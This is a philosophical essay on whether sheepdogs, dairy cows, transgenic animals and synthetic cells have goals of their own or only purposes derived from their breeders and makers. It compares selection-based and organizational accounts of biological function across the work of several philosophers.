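# Bred and Engineered Organisms Between Selection and Design: Whose Goals Do They Have?

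## The question and the range of cases

People have bred sheepdogs to gather, hold and drive livestock, using behaviour that is much older than herding. *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, a review of how dogs scent and work, lists the steps of a wolf's hunt as orienting, fixing the eyes on the prey, stalking, chasing, grabbing, killing, dissecting and eating. Breeders strengthened some of these steps and weakened others, and a border collie keeps mostly the first half of the sequence. In *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything*, published in the science magazine Cosmos, Claire Wade of the University of Sydney describes how the dog approaches a flock much as a predator would, with its head and body low, its steps quiet and its eyes fixed on the animals. The dog may then chase and sometimes bite them, but it does not go on to kill.

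According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), sheepdogs herd by instinct with minimal training. Pilarczyk, Pilarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background*, stress that a good working dog also needs proper training and early socialisation. People bred the sheepdog to herd, and it wants to herd, so whose goal is herding?

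A derived goal is one that a thing has only because some other agent has or had a purpose for it. A stone on a desk has the job of holding down paper only because someone put it to that use. An own goal belongs to the system itself, whatever caused the system to have it. A dog's hunger, for example, has causes outside the dog, among them the deaths of animals that ate too little to leave descendants, but few people would call its hunger derived for that reason. The shepherds' choices are certainly among the causes of the collie's drive to herd, but people disagree about whether they are anything more than causes.

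### Four meanings of "goal"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which can refer to the function of a trait, the good of an organism, what an animal wants, or what its maker wants from it.

The proper function of a trait is what the trait is supposed to do, as opposed to what it happens to do. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. A function is different from a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Okasha uses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the function of the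 movement was a steady oxygen supply; Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely. On either account, the plankton's goal is constant light, and the function is a different benefit that happens to vary with light.

An organism has a good of its own if things can benefit or harm it regardless of anyone else's interests. Mange is bad for a stray dog even if nobody wants the dog, while rust is bad for a car only because somebody wants to drive it. What is good for an animal can also differ from what it wants. Pilarczyk and colleagues report that herding dogs often have to make quick decisions under pressure, which can raise their stress, but that an outlet for their inherited behaviour reduces stress and frustration. A dog can be equally keen to herd whether herding is good or bad for it.

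Wanting is the hardest of the four to establish. Researchers who study animal minds usually reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of an outcome, something like a desire joined to a belief. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in which researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and watch whether the rat keeps pressing. If it does, the pressing is only a habit. Experiments also show that Portia spiders, which seem to plan detours around obstacles when they hunt, actually follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Okasha still sees no good reason to think that only humans act on inner representations of a goal.

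"The sheepdog wants to herd" can be read in two ways. The dog might represent a gathered flock and work towards it, or it might just find stalking and chasing rewarding and gather the flock as a by-product. In the second case, the dog still wants something, but not what the shepherd wants.

The maker's aim is what a breeder, engineer or developer wants the finished thing to do. With a sheepdog, the shepherd wants the flock in the pen with no sheep hurt. This aim doesn't require the dog to have any particular inner life, since a well-placed fence can serve it too.

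### Selection and design

Natural selection, artificial selection and design can each give a living thing its traits. They differ in what produces the variants, who or what picks among them, and whether anyone has the result in mind.

In natural selection, variants come from mutation and the reshuffling of parents' genes. Differences in survival and reproduction determine which variants become common, and nobody intends the result.

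In artificial selection, a population changes because people favour some variants, which still arise through mutation and the reshuffling of genes. Dutrow and colleagues (2022), in *Domestic dog lineages reveal genetic drivers of behavioral diversification*, used genetic data from more than 4,000 canids and behaviour surveys on more than 46,000 dogs to identify ten major lineages. Dutrow told NHGRI that many of the genomic changes that define those lineages also appear in modern wolves. Breeders were choosing among variants they had not created. Selection is methodical when people set out to change the breed, and unconscious when they only keep the animals or seeds they prefer and the breed changes anyway. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, describe a shift among archaeologists and botanists over the past decade towards slow, unconscious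 models of early domestication, although these scholars still disagree about what domestication is.

In design, someone works out the result beforehand and makes a variant to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains how the philosopher Karen Neander contrasts this with natural selection. On her account, a bird's wing acquired its function over a long history of reproduction, whereas a hammer has its function at once, provided that its designer believes or hopes it will have the desired effect and selects it for that purpose. A methodical breeder has some of the designer's foresight but has to wait for a suitable variant to appear.

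The cases below run from least to most human involvement.

| Case | What produces the variants | Who or what picks | Is the result in anyone's mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves adapting to life near people | Mutation and reshuffling of genes | Survival and reproduction around human settlements | No |
| Pedigree dog | Mutation and reshuffling, with many variants already present in wolves | Breeders, within the limits of what survives | Yes, for the traits they judge |
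| Transgenic crop | Engineers, for the inserted gene; mutation and past breeding for the rest | Developers, through laboratory and field tests | Yes, for the inserted trait |
| Cell with a synthesized genome | Chemists build the DNA, largely copying a natural sequence | Researchers, from among the cells that live | Yes, for the changes they make; much less for what they copy |
| De novo organism | Designers | Designers, then whether the thing stays alive | Yes, for the whole plan |

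The history of dogs includes both of the top two rows. In *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, Morrill and colleagues (2022) think it likely that prehistoric wolves adapted to feeding on human refuse, changing in body, behaviour, metabolism and reproduction. They find little evidence that anyone bred dogs on purpose until about 2,000 years ago, and they call the modern breed, with its physical ideal and pure bloodline, a Victorian invention. They conclude that the behaviours now considered typical of a breed mostly come from thousands of years of adaptation before breeds existed. A pedigree dog therefore has traits from both rows, and a breeder's plan may have shaped its coat far more than its stalking.

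The case at the bottom of the table is the de novo organism, which people build entirely from non-living materials. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, treats an organism wholly designed and constructed by humans as a promised product of synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems. Such an organism interests philosophers because it would have the organization of a living thing but no evolutionary history.

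The order is rough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that no sharp line separates natural from cultural functions in domesticated species. Seedless grapes still serve the vine's reproduction, although they can no longer spread seed and so look like a purely human product. They attract people, who eat them and then propagate the vine by other means.

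### What breeders want, what they test and what they get

Even where people plainly did the choosing, "they chose this trait" can refer to three levels: the maker's aim, the selection criterion, and the organism's resulting drives and traits. The selection criterion is the test people actually apply when they decide which variants to keep.

German Shepherds show why the levels need separate names. *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog* covers 373 dogs that had taken a standard Swedish behaviour test. The dogs fell into two groups on genetic data alone, and their merits showed that one was a show population and the other a working population. The groups differed on most of the behaviour scores, and the differences were closely associated with boldness, the dog's place on a scale from shy to bold. Suppose a show breeder's aim is a handsome dog with steady nerves,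 but the criterion is success in the ring, which depends mainly on looks. The result is a whole dog, including a temperament that may have shifted without anyone testing for it. The comparison shows that two populations of one breed, with different criteria, ended up with different behaviour, but not how much of the gap comes from show breeders neglecting behaviour and how much from working breeders selecting for it.

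### Two accounts of function

Philosophers of biology have two leading accounts of what makes something a trait's function, and the choice between them affects what one says about the sheepdog.

On the selection account, also called the etiological account, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why selection favoured traits of its kind. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, trace it to a two-part definition by Wright: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Taken literally, this means that a heart's effects explain its own existence. In later versions, hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped blood and the animals that had them left more offspring. This history also sets the standard for malfunction, so a heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning because it fails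 to do what selection favoured hearts for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, defenders of the account ground biological functions wholly in natural selection, without appealing to design or intention. Sheepdogs are a difficult case for this view because shepherds, who had intentions, did some of the selecting.

The organizational account, which Mossio and colleagues defend, instead defines a part's function by what the part does now. A part has a function if it helps to maintain the organization of a system, that organization produces and maintains the part, and the system makes several distinct structures that contribute in different ways. A heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body grows and feeds the heart, and the body has many other organs with other jobs. A candle flame keeps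 itself alight by melting and vaporizing wax and drawing in oxygen, but it fails the third condition because everything in it contributes to one undivided pattern, so its parts have no functions. The standard of success comes from the system's own conditions of existence, because such a system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist.

The selection and organizational accounts of function mostly agree about ordinary wild animals. They disagree about an organism made from scratch, whose heart-like pump would keep it alive but would not descend from earlier pumps. *Organism and Artifact?* calls such organisms "Paley organisms", after William Paley, the theologian who inferred a divine designer from the fitness of living things. The paper argues that the selection account cannot handle their functions and that the organizational account can.

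### Autonomy, and why breeding is a test

A related contrast sets organisms apart from machines. A system is autonomous if the norms that govern it arise from within, and heteronomous if something outside sets them. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who gave this idea much of its modern form, define an autopoietic, or self-producing, system in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) as a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network running and mark its boundary. A cell is the standard example. Such a system is autonomous in their sense because it subordinates every change to maintaining its own organization. A car does not qualify because other processes made its parts and it produces something other than itself.

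The philosopher Evan Thompson, who works in the tradition that grew out of Varela's ideas, contrasts self-governed organisms with machines governed from outside. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote his example of a living cell, which determines itself, and a bank machine, which human design controls from outside. Maturana would not have agreed. On his theory, as Villalobos and Ward explain it, the structure of any physical system determines how it responds. Someone who presses the button on a tape recorder triggers it without instructing it, and the same holds for acting on a cell. Maturana also denied that living things have purposes. The contrast therefore comes from the later tradition and is not a doctrine that both founders held.

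Thompson's examples of the cell and the bank machine don't establish that a goal given from outside can never be a system's own, because the two differ in two ways. People specified what the bank machine should do but not what a wild cell should do, and only the cell maintains itself. From these two cases alone, we can't tell whether the bank machine's goal is derived because it came from people or because of the kind of thing a bank machine is.

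Human choices shaped the collie's drive to herd, but the collie digests, heals and feels for itself like any other dog. If a goal from outside can never be a system's own, then the drive to herd is not the collie's own, however eagerly it heads for the sheep. One could avoid this conclusion by arguing that selection doesn't give an organism a goal, because breeders only favoured variants that already existed. That argument is harder to make for the engineered organisms further down the table, because people write some of their genetic variants.

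The sheepdog has a drive to eat, which no breeder had to put there, and a drive to herd, which breeders worked on for generations. If both drives move the dog in the same way, someone who calls only the herding drive borrowed has to explain why the breeders' part in its history should make that difference.

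## The view that human choice turns organisms into artifacts

On one view, breeding changes what kind of thing an animal is. A border collie exists because shepherds wanted help with sheep, whereas a wolf exists whether or not anyone has a use for it. The collie is therefore an artifact, like a hammer or a table, and herding is the shepherds' purpose just as driving nails is the carpenter's. Most of the philosophers who have defended something like this were writing about the environment, and their claims about cows and crops followed from their attempts to say what is special about wild nature.

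### Animals as products

The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott put the view most bluntly in his 1980 essay "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair", where he called domestic animals living artifacts. He was defending the land ethic of the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by their effect on the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals. Campaigners concerned with the suffering of individual animals had complained that factory farms frustrate the natural behaviour of chickens and calves. Callicott replied that one might almost as well talk about the natural behaviour of tables and chairs.

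Callicott's main reason was that people have bred dependence into livestock. A cheetah in a zoo is a captive because its nature suits it to life outside, but he argued that cows, pigs, sheep and chickens are not captives, because breeders made them so docile, stupid and dependent that they have no free life to return to. He predicted that if farmers turned them all loose, most would starve or freeze in the first winter.

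This argument is stronger than the remark about tables suggests. If Callicott is right about docility, breeders shaped what cows want. They bred the cow to stand quietly for milking, rather than forcing a free animal into service. Its wants would then be parts of the product, as a spring is part of a clock. That would weaken the obvious objection that a cow isn't an artifact because, unlike a table, it wants things.

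Callicott's own predictions weaken the comparison, though. He also imagined that some of the released animals might survive, recover traits of their wild ancestors and become leaner, hardier and smarter. A table left in a forest does not turn back into a tree. He gave the mustangs of the American West as a real example, and in *My Reply* he later added burros and razorback pigs to the domestic animals that already live in wild habitats.

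Callicott needs a general account of artifacts to put cows and tables in one category, and Katz (1993) gives one in *Artefacts and Functions*. In Katz's account, an artifact would not exist if no human had foreseen a use for it, while natural things exist independently of what anyone wants from them. Following the philosopher Andrew Brennan, Katz holds that natural things have no intrinsic function. Mountain lions may keep down the number of deer, but nobody made them for that, and calling this their role is a metaphor.

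Katz counts domesticated animals, engineered species, tree plantations and food crops as living artifacts. He would even include a forest that people had designed to replicate a natural one and that developed by the same ecological principles, because it would exist as a result of human intentions. On his view, a thing's present characteristics don't affect whether it is an artifact. Katz then borrows from Kant, who held that we must treat persons as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Katz argues that natural things can be ends in themselves because they exist apart from human projects, whereas artifacts can only be means.

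Katz adds that a human purpose is necessary but not sufficient for something to be an artifact. He would hesitate to call a planned child an artifact, for instance, but he doesn't explain what makes the difference. The most natural explanations, that a child grows by itself and has wants of its own, also apply to a calf.

### How deep the change goes

Katz's test mostly sorts things into two groups, although people have altered some organisms far more than others. In *Patenting and Transgenic Organisms*, Lee (2003) calls living things that people have transformed to suit their purposes "biotic artefacts", and she thinks deeper technical control makes an organism more of an artifact.

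In a later chapter for *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* (2009), Lee distinguishes three kinds of control. Craft breeders have worked by trial and error since people first domesticated plants and animals about ten thousand years ago. In the twentieth century, breeders used Mendel's genetics to produce hybrids more precisely. Since the 1970s, biotechnologists have worked on DNA directly. Craft breeders and hybridizers cross varieties of the same species, so they stay fairly close to what natural evolution could have done. Genetic engineers can move DNA between species and even between kingdoms. Lee argues that neither evolution nor traditional breeding could have given a tomato plant a gene from a flounder.

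She finds the same idea in patent law, which protects inventions but not products of nature. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, could patent a bacterium he had developed to break down spilled oil. Museums had to adjust too. The Science Museum in London collects artifacts rather than organisms, but in 1989 it acquired two freeze-dried mice from Harvard Medical School. Harvard's scientists had engineered this strain, the oncomouse, to carry a gene involved in breast cancer.

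Lee considers an objection from the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger that it seems odd to reclassify a whole animal as an artifact because of one protein. Engineers have given some cows a human DNA sequence so that their milk contains a human protein. Such a cow still eats, digests and mates like any other, and only a laboratory test of its milk would show the difference.

Lee answers that the depth of the change matters more than its extent. This animal could not have existed unless someone had manipulated its genome, so being transgenic is part of what it is, and calling it simply a cow is misleading. The foreign DNA has "hijacked" some of its mechanisms, which now serve a human purpose instead of the animal's own end of producing milk with the proteins peculiar to its kind. In a note, Lee grants that one could say something similar about ordinary dairy cows, whose milk goes to people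 instead of calves, but she sees a crucial difference because a dairy cow still produces cow's milk. In *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, Lee calls the change "ontological", meaning that it alters what kind of thing exists and not just how people produce it.

Lee makes a good case that the human protein has only a human purpose, since the cow has no use for it. The case that the whole cow has only a human purpose is much weaker, because engineers can divert an animal's mechanisms from its own end only if it has one. Lee would reply that a transgenic cow only appears to pursue its own end, and that this appearance vanishes once we ask what the animal really is. But even if the cow is a new kind of thing, it could still be an animal with its own ends.

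One of Lee's examples also supports this. In 1985 scientists put the gene for human growth hormone into pig embryos, and nineteen pigs were born with it. They had deformed bodies and skulls, some had ulcers or arthritis, and all were sterile. Lee writes that these animals suffered. People had altered them at the level she considers decisive, yet the arthritis was bad for the pigs themselves, not only for the project.

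### Needs and natural selection

A pig can feel pain, so it is easy to see how something could be bad for it, but this is harder to see for plants and bacteria. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that a plant needs sunlight and water only in the sense that a car needs petrol. The car won't run without petrol and the plant won't grow without water, but meeting these needs doesn't serve any good of the car's or the plant's own. On his view, people assign plants their functions, such as giving shade or grain, and the plants need whatever those functions require.

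Feinberg's claim is stronger than Callicott's or Katz's in one respect, because it covers wild plants that nobody made. It is weaker in another, because he regarded pain as an evil in itself and so had no reason to treat a cow like a car.

Weeds are a problem for Feinberg's view. A gardener may only want bindweed dead, but the bindweed still needs water. Feinberg could answer that it needs water only in the sense that it won't grow without it, just as an unwanted car won't run without petrol, and that growing does the bindweed no good. That position is consistent, but it no longer relies on human interests. The remaining disagreement is about whether growing can be good for a plant.

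R. G. Frey, another critic of the idea that plants have a good of their own, pointed out that a tractor needs oil to run well. As Katz summarizes the challenge, if needing things is enough for having a good, tractors have one too. Gary Varner, an environmental philosopher who wanted to defend the interests of plants, looked for something that plants have and tractors lack.

Varner first distinguished taking an interest in something from having an interest in it. Someone who has never heard of vitamin C takes no interest in it but still has an interest in getting some. He then proposed that an organism without feelings has a biological interest in something if and only if that thing helps to fulfil one of its biological functions. He used a version of the selection account to define those functions.

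Trees have leaves because leaves that captured light helped earlier trees survive and reproduce. A tree therefore has an interest in sunlight, whatever anyone wants from it. A tractor's fuel pump also does a job, but it is there because a designer chose it. Varner concluded that artifacts have no biological functions or interests because natural selection did not produce them.

That conclusion implies that most bred organisms have purposes of their own, not only borrowed ones. A wheat plant has roots and leaves because roots and leaves helped its wild ancestors, so by Varner's test it has interests in water and light, however much farmers have changed the rest of it. The test is less clear about traits that farmers favoured, such as ears that hold their ripe grain until harvest. It firmly excludes only an organism with no naturally selected ancestors. If someone built a cell from scratch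 and its membrane later tore, the tear would not count as a biological malfunction, even if it killed the cell. Varner accepted that some possible organisms would have no biological interests, and that his case for the interests of living things was therefore incomplete.

### Organisms without ancestors

Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, argues that synthetic biologists are on the way to making organisms of roughly this sort. Breeders and ordinary genetic engineers begin with a living organism and modify it. Even a transgenic cow gets nearly all of its genome from earlier cows. Synthetic biologists, as Preston describes them, instead assemble a genome from "bio-bricks", pieces of DNA with a known structure and function, following a human plan throughout. He recognizes that researchers at the time were putting their synthetic DNA into existing cells, but he takes their aim to be an entirely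 new organism. Such an organism would lack descent with modification from earlier life, which he considers a core feature of Darwinian evolution.

Callicott and Katz draw the important boundary between wild and domesticated organisms. Preston draws it between synthesized organisms and all others, since collies, wheat and transgenic cows remain connected to evolutionary history. His argument therefore can't show that a sheepdog is an artifact. He is mainly interested in what breaking that connection means for ethics, and concludes that environmental ethicists who value the evolutionary process for its own sake may draw a moral line at synthetic biology. Hettinger, in his course outline *Christopher Preston, Synthetic Biology*, disagrees that the products of synthetic biology are as artificial as anything can be.

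The philosopher Sune Holm replied to Preston by looking at what synthetic biologists had made. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell with a chemically synthesized genome. They had copied the genome of a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, added a few "watermarks", and put the copy into a living cell without its original genome. The new cell could replicate itself.

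Holm argued that the genome does descend from earlier life, because apart from the watermarks it reproduces one that evolved, even if chemists were an unusual part of the route. He also pointed out that the researchers took the rest of the cell, including structures it needs for its metabolism, from an organism that had evolved in the ordinary way. He added that biologists at the time were poor at designing genomes from scratch, and he expected them to go on mostly copying natural ones with useful changes.

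This seems right about the 2010 cell. Its genes have the sequences they have because those sequences worked in earlier bacteria, and the chemists relied on that when they copied them. Holm's expectation about future genomes, however, depended on how well people could design them when he wrote. He also accepts that Preston's description fits another line of research, in which scientists try to assemble simple living cells, or protocells, from non-living chemicals. Such a protocell would have no ancestors, but Preston's argument alone would not establish that it had no goals. That conclusion requires a further assumption, such as Varner's, that only a history of natural selection can give a simple organism interests.

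### The argument in steps

None of these philosophers set out to prove that a sheepdog's goals are borrowed, and they disagree about which organisms are artifacts. Still, one can build the following argument out of what they say:

1. People caused the organism to exist with the traits it has, because they wanted it to serve a purpose.
2. Anything that people bring into existence to serve a purpose is an artifact, and exists for that purpose.
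3. So the organism exists for its makers' purpose.
4. Anything that exists for its makers' purpose has no goals of its own. (This is the disputed step.)
5. So any goals that the organism has are derived from its makers.

The opening claim, that people gave the organism its traits, is nearly true of a cell built from scratch. It is a large exaggeration for dogs, because much of their behavior is older than any breed. A defender could limit the claim to traits that people did choose, but the conclusion would then cover a collie's herding and not its hunger. Katz's planned child is an apparent counterexample to premise 2, the rule that whatever people produce for a purpose is an artifact.

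The argument depends mostly on the step from "made for a purpose" to "has no goals of its own". A thermostat is no better evidence for this step than Thompson's bank machine, since it also has no wants and doesn't maintain itself. Ordinary artifacts like these still make the step tempting, because a thermostat seems to aim at a warm room only if somebody wants one. If nobody did, it would be hard to say what the thermostat was trying to achieve. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler have argued directly against this step.

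The oncomouse is a better test. Scientists engineered it to develop cancer, so a tumour serves their purpose, but the tumour is also bad for the mouse. If the mouse had no good apart from its makers' purpose, the tumour could not harm it. An animal's good is different from its goals, but the mouse also looks for food and tries to escape from a hand, and nobody engineered it to do either.

Callicott's later position fits badly with the disputed step. He wrote a retraction in 1988, and in *'Back Together Again' Again* (Callicott 1998) he repudiates many of the conclusions of his 1980 essay. He now places livestock in what the philosopher Mary Midgley called the mixed community of people and domestic animals. In his account, early farmers made an implicit bargain with their animals, offering food and protection in return for eventual slaughter, and factory farmers break it by treating the animals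 as objects when they are subjects. Yet he still calls cattle, pigs and chickens "meat animals", on the grounds that breeders selected them for meat, which is historically why they exist. He still thinks these animals exist for a human purpose, but no longer thinks this makes them like tables.

Someone could still make a narrower argument, that a collie is a subject with plenty of goals of its own but herding isn't one of them because shepherds put it there. But the fact that shepherds changed the animal isn't enough to show this. A hard winter that kills the weakest dogs changes which genes the next generation carries, just as a shepherd does by breeding only from the keenest pups.

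## Functions come from selection, whoever does the selecting

Breeding by shepherds and hard winters both leave some dogs with more descendants than others. If a trait's function depends only on what past selection favoured it for, it may not matter whether that selection came from a shepherd or a winter. Getting the dog to herd would then be a biological function of a collie's herding drive, in the same sense that pumping blood is a function of its heart.

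### How a history gives a trait its function

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has a function if it is there because of something it does. He wanted to separate functions from lucky accidents, and *Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton 2020) uses two of his examples. A steel belt buckle may save its wearer by stopping a bullet, but that isn't why the buckle is there. A small nut that shakes loose in an engine may land under a valve-adjustment screw and make the engine run better by correcting a badly set valve, but it is there only by chance.

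The philosopher Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. In one of his examples, a scientist notices a break in a hose that carries gas to a laser, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because of the break. The formula therefore implies, absurdly, that the break's function is to let out gas.

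Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who developed the selection account in the 1980s and 1990s, avoided this result by requiring a history of copying. On Millikan's version, a trait has a function if it is there because similar traits helped ancestors to reproduce and selection favoured the traits for that help. Hearts meet this condition because they descend from earlier hearts that pumped, but the break in the hose doesn't, because it isn't a copy of earlier breaks.

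Neander defined a trait's function as whatever earlier traits of its type did to raise their bearers' inclusive fitness and so spread the genes behind the trait. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring or through relatives.

A heart's selected function depends on what its ancestors' hearts were selected for, so even a heart that has never worked can malfunction. Kingma counts this as one of two recognized advantages over philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 causal role account. The other is that a selected function explains why the trait exists. On Cummins's account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system, whatever the part's history. In biology, that capacity is usually survival and reproduction. A stopped heart contributes to neither, so without some further standard it has no function and therefore cannot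 malfunction.

Boorse accepted a similar result for artifacts, holding that a broken artifact has no function until someone repairs it. Eaton asks what "repair" could then mean. Repairing a spoon with a hole in it means restoring its ability to do what a spoon is for, so the spoon must have had a function while it was broken.

### Cows that recruit farmers

Millikan's definition doesn't depend on who or what made some animals reproduce more than others. Neander nevertheless distinguished biological functions, which need a long history of natural selection, from the functions of artifacts, which a designer can assign immediately. John Basl and Sune Holm, writing about synthetic organisms, also held that selection by people isn't natural selection and so produces only engineering functions.

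Kingma disagrees, and her main example is the Holstein dairy cow, which gives far more milk than its calf could drink. People would judge that a Holstein giving only enough milk for its calf was not functioning as it should. A critic could say that this standard belongs to the farmer, and that the milk's biological function is still to feed the calf. The surplus doesn't seem good for the cow, since a vet told Kingma that a Holstein "is bred to the brink of physiological collapse".

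Kingma compares Holstein milk with nectar. Making nectar takes energy, but it helps a flower reproduce because bees come for it and carry pollen. Aphids produce a sweet fluid that ants eat, and the ants protect the aphids. Similarly, Holsteins have outcompeted other cattle because people protect and breed the cows that give the most milk. Kingma concludes that the milk now has the function of securing human protection and helping the cows reproduce, as well as feeding calves. She makes the same argument about the oversized breasts of meat chickens, and about wheat that holds its seeds together for the harvest instead of scattering them. She also suggests, half joking, that cows domesticated people, since dairying favoured adults who could digest milk.

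Kingma imagines bees claiming that nectar has only an engineering function because they selectively bred the flowers. Nobody would accept this from the bees, and she sees no better reason to accept the same claim from people about the plants and animals they breed. Saying that bees belong to nature and that breeders interfere with it does not justify treating the two cases differently. If "natural" selection excludes selection by people, far too many traits of farm animals and crops lose their biological functions. If it includes selection by people, the word "natural" adds nothing to the account of function.

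The comparison with bees is a good argument against the claim that human choice cancels a biological function. It is weaker against the idea that human choice adds a second function of another kind, because some breeders know what sort of cow they want, whereas bees have no plan for flowers.

If any kind of selection can create functions, then so can a monstrous kind. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagined a dictator whose scientists induce a mutation that leaves some of his subjects nearly blind and in constant pain when they use their eyes. The dictator has those without the mutation killed before they can have children, so the mutation spreads over the generations. On the selection account, the damaged eyes seem to be doing what they should, because the damage spared these people's ancestors. Plantinga thought such eyes were obviously not functioning properly.

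A defender could answer that seeing remains the function of eyes because they were selected for it for far longer than the dictator had ruled. That only postpones the difficulty, since the dictator's policy could last for thousands of generations. Kingma's treatment of the Holstein suggests accepting the result instead. The mutation leads powerful people to let its bearers breed, as surplus milk does for the cow.

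This is less outrageous than it sounds, because a function in this sense need not be a good thing. Eaton quotes Millikan's remark that normative terms "can indicate any kind of measure from which actual departures are possible". The eyes meet a terrible standard set by their history. But if the dictator's subjects have functional eyes that are bad for them, we can't infer what is good for an organism from its functions, as Gary Varner hoped to do for plants.

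### Traits that the parents lack

A selection history also needs inheritance, and some organisms that people produce don't inherit their most valued traits in the usual way. Seedless watermelons, for example, can't reproduce. Growers make each generation by crossing two parental lines that both have seeds, so no seedless melon has a seedless parent.

Kingma argues that seedlessness still has a history of selection. People enjoyed earlier seedless melons, so growers repeated the cross that had produced them. The earlier melons helped bring about the later ones without being their parents. The growers' knowledge of which lines to cross is part of what passes from one generation to the next.

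Kingma uses soldier ants to show that a trait can have a biological function even if the parents lack it. Biologists have no doubt that the traits of soldier ants have functions, yet the queens and males that produce soldiers are not soldiers themselves. Soldiers that defend their colony well make their queen more likely to reproduce, and later generations then include similar soldiers. A trait can therefore exist because of earlier individuals that had it but left no offspring.

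An ant queen carries everything she needs to produce soldiers, whereas part of the recipe for a seedless melon exists only in growers' knowledge. The ants therefore show that the parents can lack the trait, but not that human knowledge can take over part of the role of genes. Kingma's next case depends on knowledge taking over nearly all of that role.

She imagines a team that wants to build a simple glowing cell from non-living materials. The team follows a published paper on an earlier self-assembling cell, adds fluorescent molecules and succeeds at the first attempt. The new organism, which she calls FAP, has no living parent. Preston would say it has no causal connection to evolutionary history.

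Kingma replies that FAP has a different kind of ancestry. It is a modified copy of the earlier cell, which engineers would have reached only after many rounds of trial and error. Cars have similar histories, since each new engine draws on the successes and mistakes of earlier ones. FAP inherited its traits through academic papers, computer code and people's minds. Kingma thinks that if a seedless melon can inherit a trait partly through human knowledge, FAP can inherit its traits that way too. The functions of its parts then count as biological because FAP is an organism, no matter who selected those parts.

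This is convincing for parts that FAP copies from a cell that worked, but less so for the first working cell in the series. The engineers would have built on failed prototypes because those looked promising, not because their membranes had kept anything alive. When a membrane first held a cell together, no earlier membrane in that series would have been copied for doing so. The selection account therefore seems to give membranes this function only from the next generation on, unless the designers' intentions can give the first one a function before then.

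A creature that appeared by chance would not even have prototypes. Philosophers have long debated such creatures, and Kingma's version is the "swamplion", a lion that forms by chance from the molecules in a swamp. It is indistinguishable from any other lion, and its heart pumps blood. But no earlier heart explains why this one exists, so on the selection account its heart has no function. Kingma's argument shows that designed organisms are not like the swamplion, but the swamplion remains a problem for the selection account.

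Millikan and Neander both accepted the odd result. Their account covers the functions that biologists attribute to real organisms, and no real organism came about in this way. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of function, but it doesn't work for goals. If the swamplion crept up on an antelope, it would be very hard to deny that it was after the antelope. Holm, who has his own thought experiment about a designed organism called Arto, goes further in *Organism and Artifact?* and rejects the selection account for designed organisms.

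### From basset hounds to forks

Kingma extends biological functions to things that people make. Eaton starts from ordinary artifacts and argues that they get their functions in much the same way as organisms do. She connects the two through bio-artifacts, because people have shaped them deliberately and they also have a history of selection.

Eaton argues against the common view that an artifact's function is whatever its maker intended. A maker's goal may guide how they shape the material, but she thinks it would take something like magic to transfer that goal into an inanimate object. Makers can also be wrong about what their products are for. Thomas Edison expected people to use the phonograph for dictation, talking books and recording the last words of the dying, and he added music almost as an afterthought.

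She also rejects the opposite view, that a thing's function is whatever people do with it. According to one survey she cites, only one paper clip in ten ever holds papers together. A fire extinguisher may hang on a kitchen wall for years without putting out a fire.

Eaton's example of a bio-artifact is the basset hound. People bred bassets to track small game, and Eaton attributes their long ears to this work, because the ears and the loose skin at the throat trap scent. The ears also let in little air and easily become infected. Americans have mostly stopped hunting with bassets, but breeders still select for long ears because people find them cute. Biologists call this exaptation, when a trait takes on a new function. Because breeders now keep the ears long for their looks, Eaton counts pleasing people as a proper function of the ears, not merely a use people make of them.

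On a strict reading, this history requires that the ears really trapped scent, not just that breeders believed they did. Eaton reports no test of this. If the breeders were wrong, selection favoured the ears for something else, perhaps for looking right to people who held the belief. A breeder's reason for choosing a trait is therefore not always the trait's function, and we need evidence to tell whether breeders know what they are selecting for.

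Eaton gives a similar account of the table fork, which developed in stages. Early forks had two widely spaced prongs for holding meat while someone carved it. Later ones gained a third and a fourth, which made them better at carrying food to the mouth. People kept reproducing the versions that suited them. Eaton admits that forks have no genes and don't reproduce themselves, but she thinks the resemblance is close enough for selection to give forks their function too.

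The philosophers of technology Houkes and Vermaas (2009) disagree. In *Produced to Use*, they argue that no existing selection theory fits how people use and design artifacts. They tie an artifact's function to a use plan, a series of actions that leads to some goal, which designers work out and pass on to users. The same aspirin tablet is a painkiller in a plan for treating a headache and a blood thinner in a plan for preventing clots. Similarly, one could say that a basset's ears are for trapping scent in a hunter's plan and for looking appealing in a pet owner's, whatever the breed's history.

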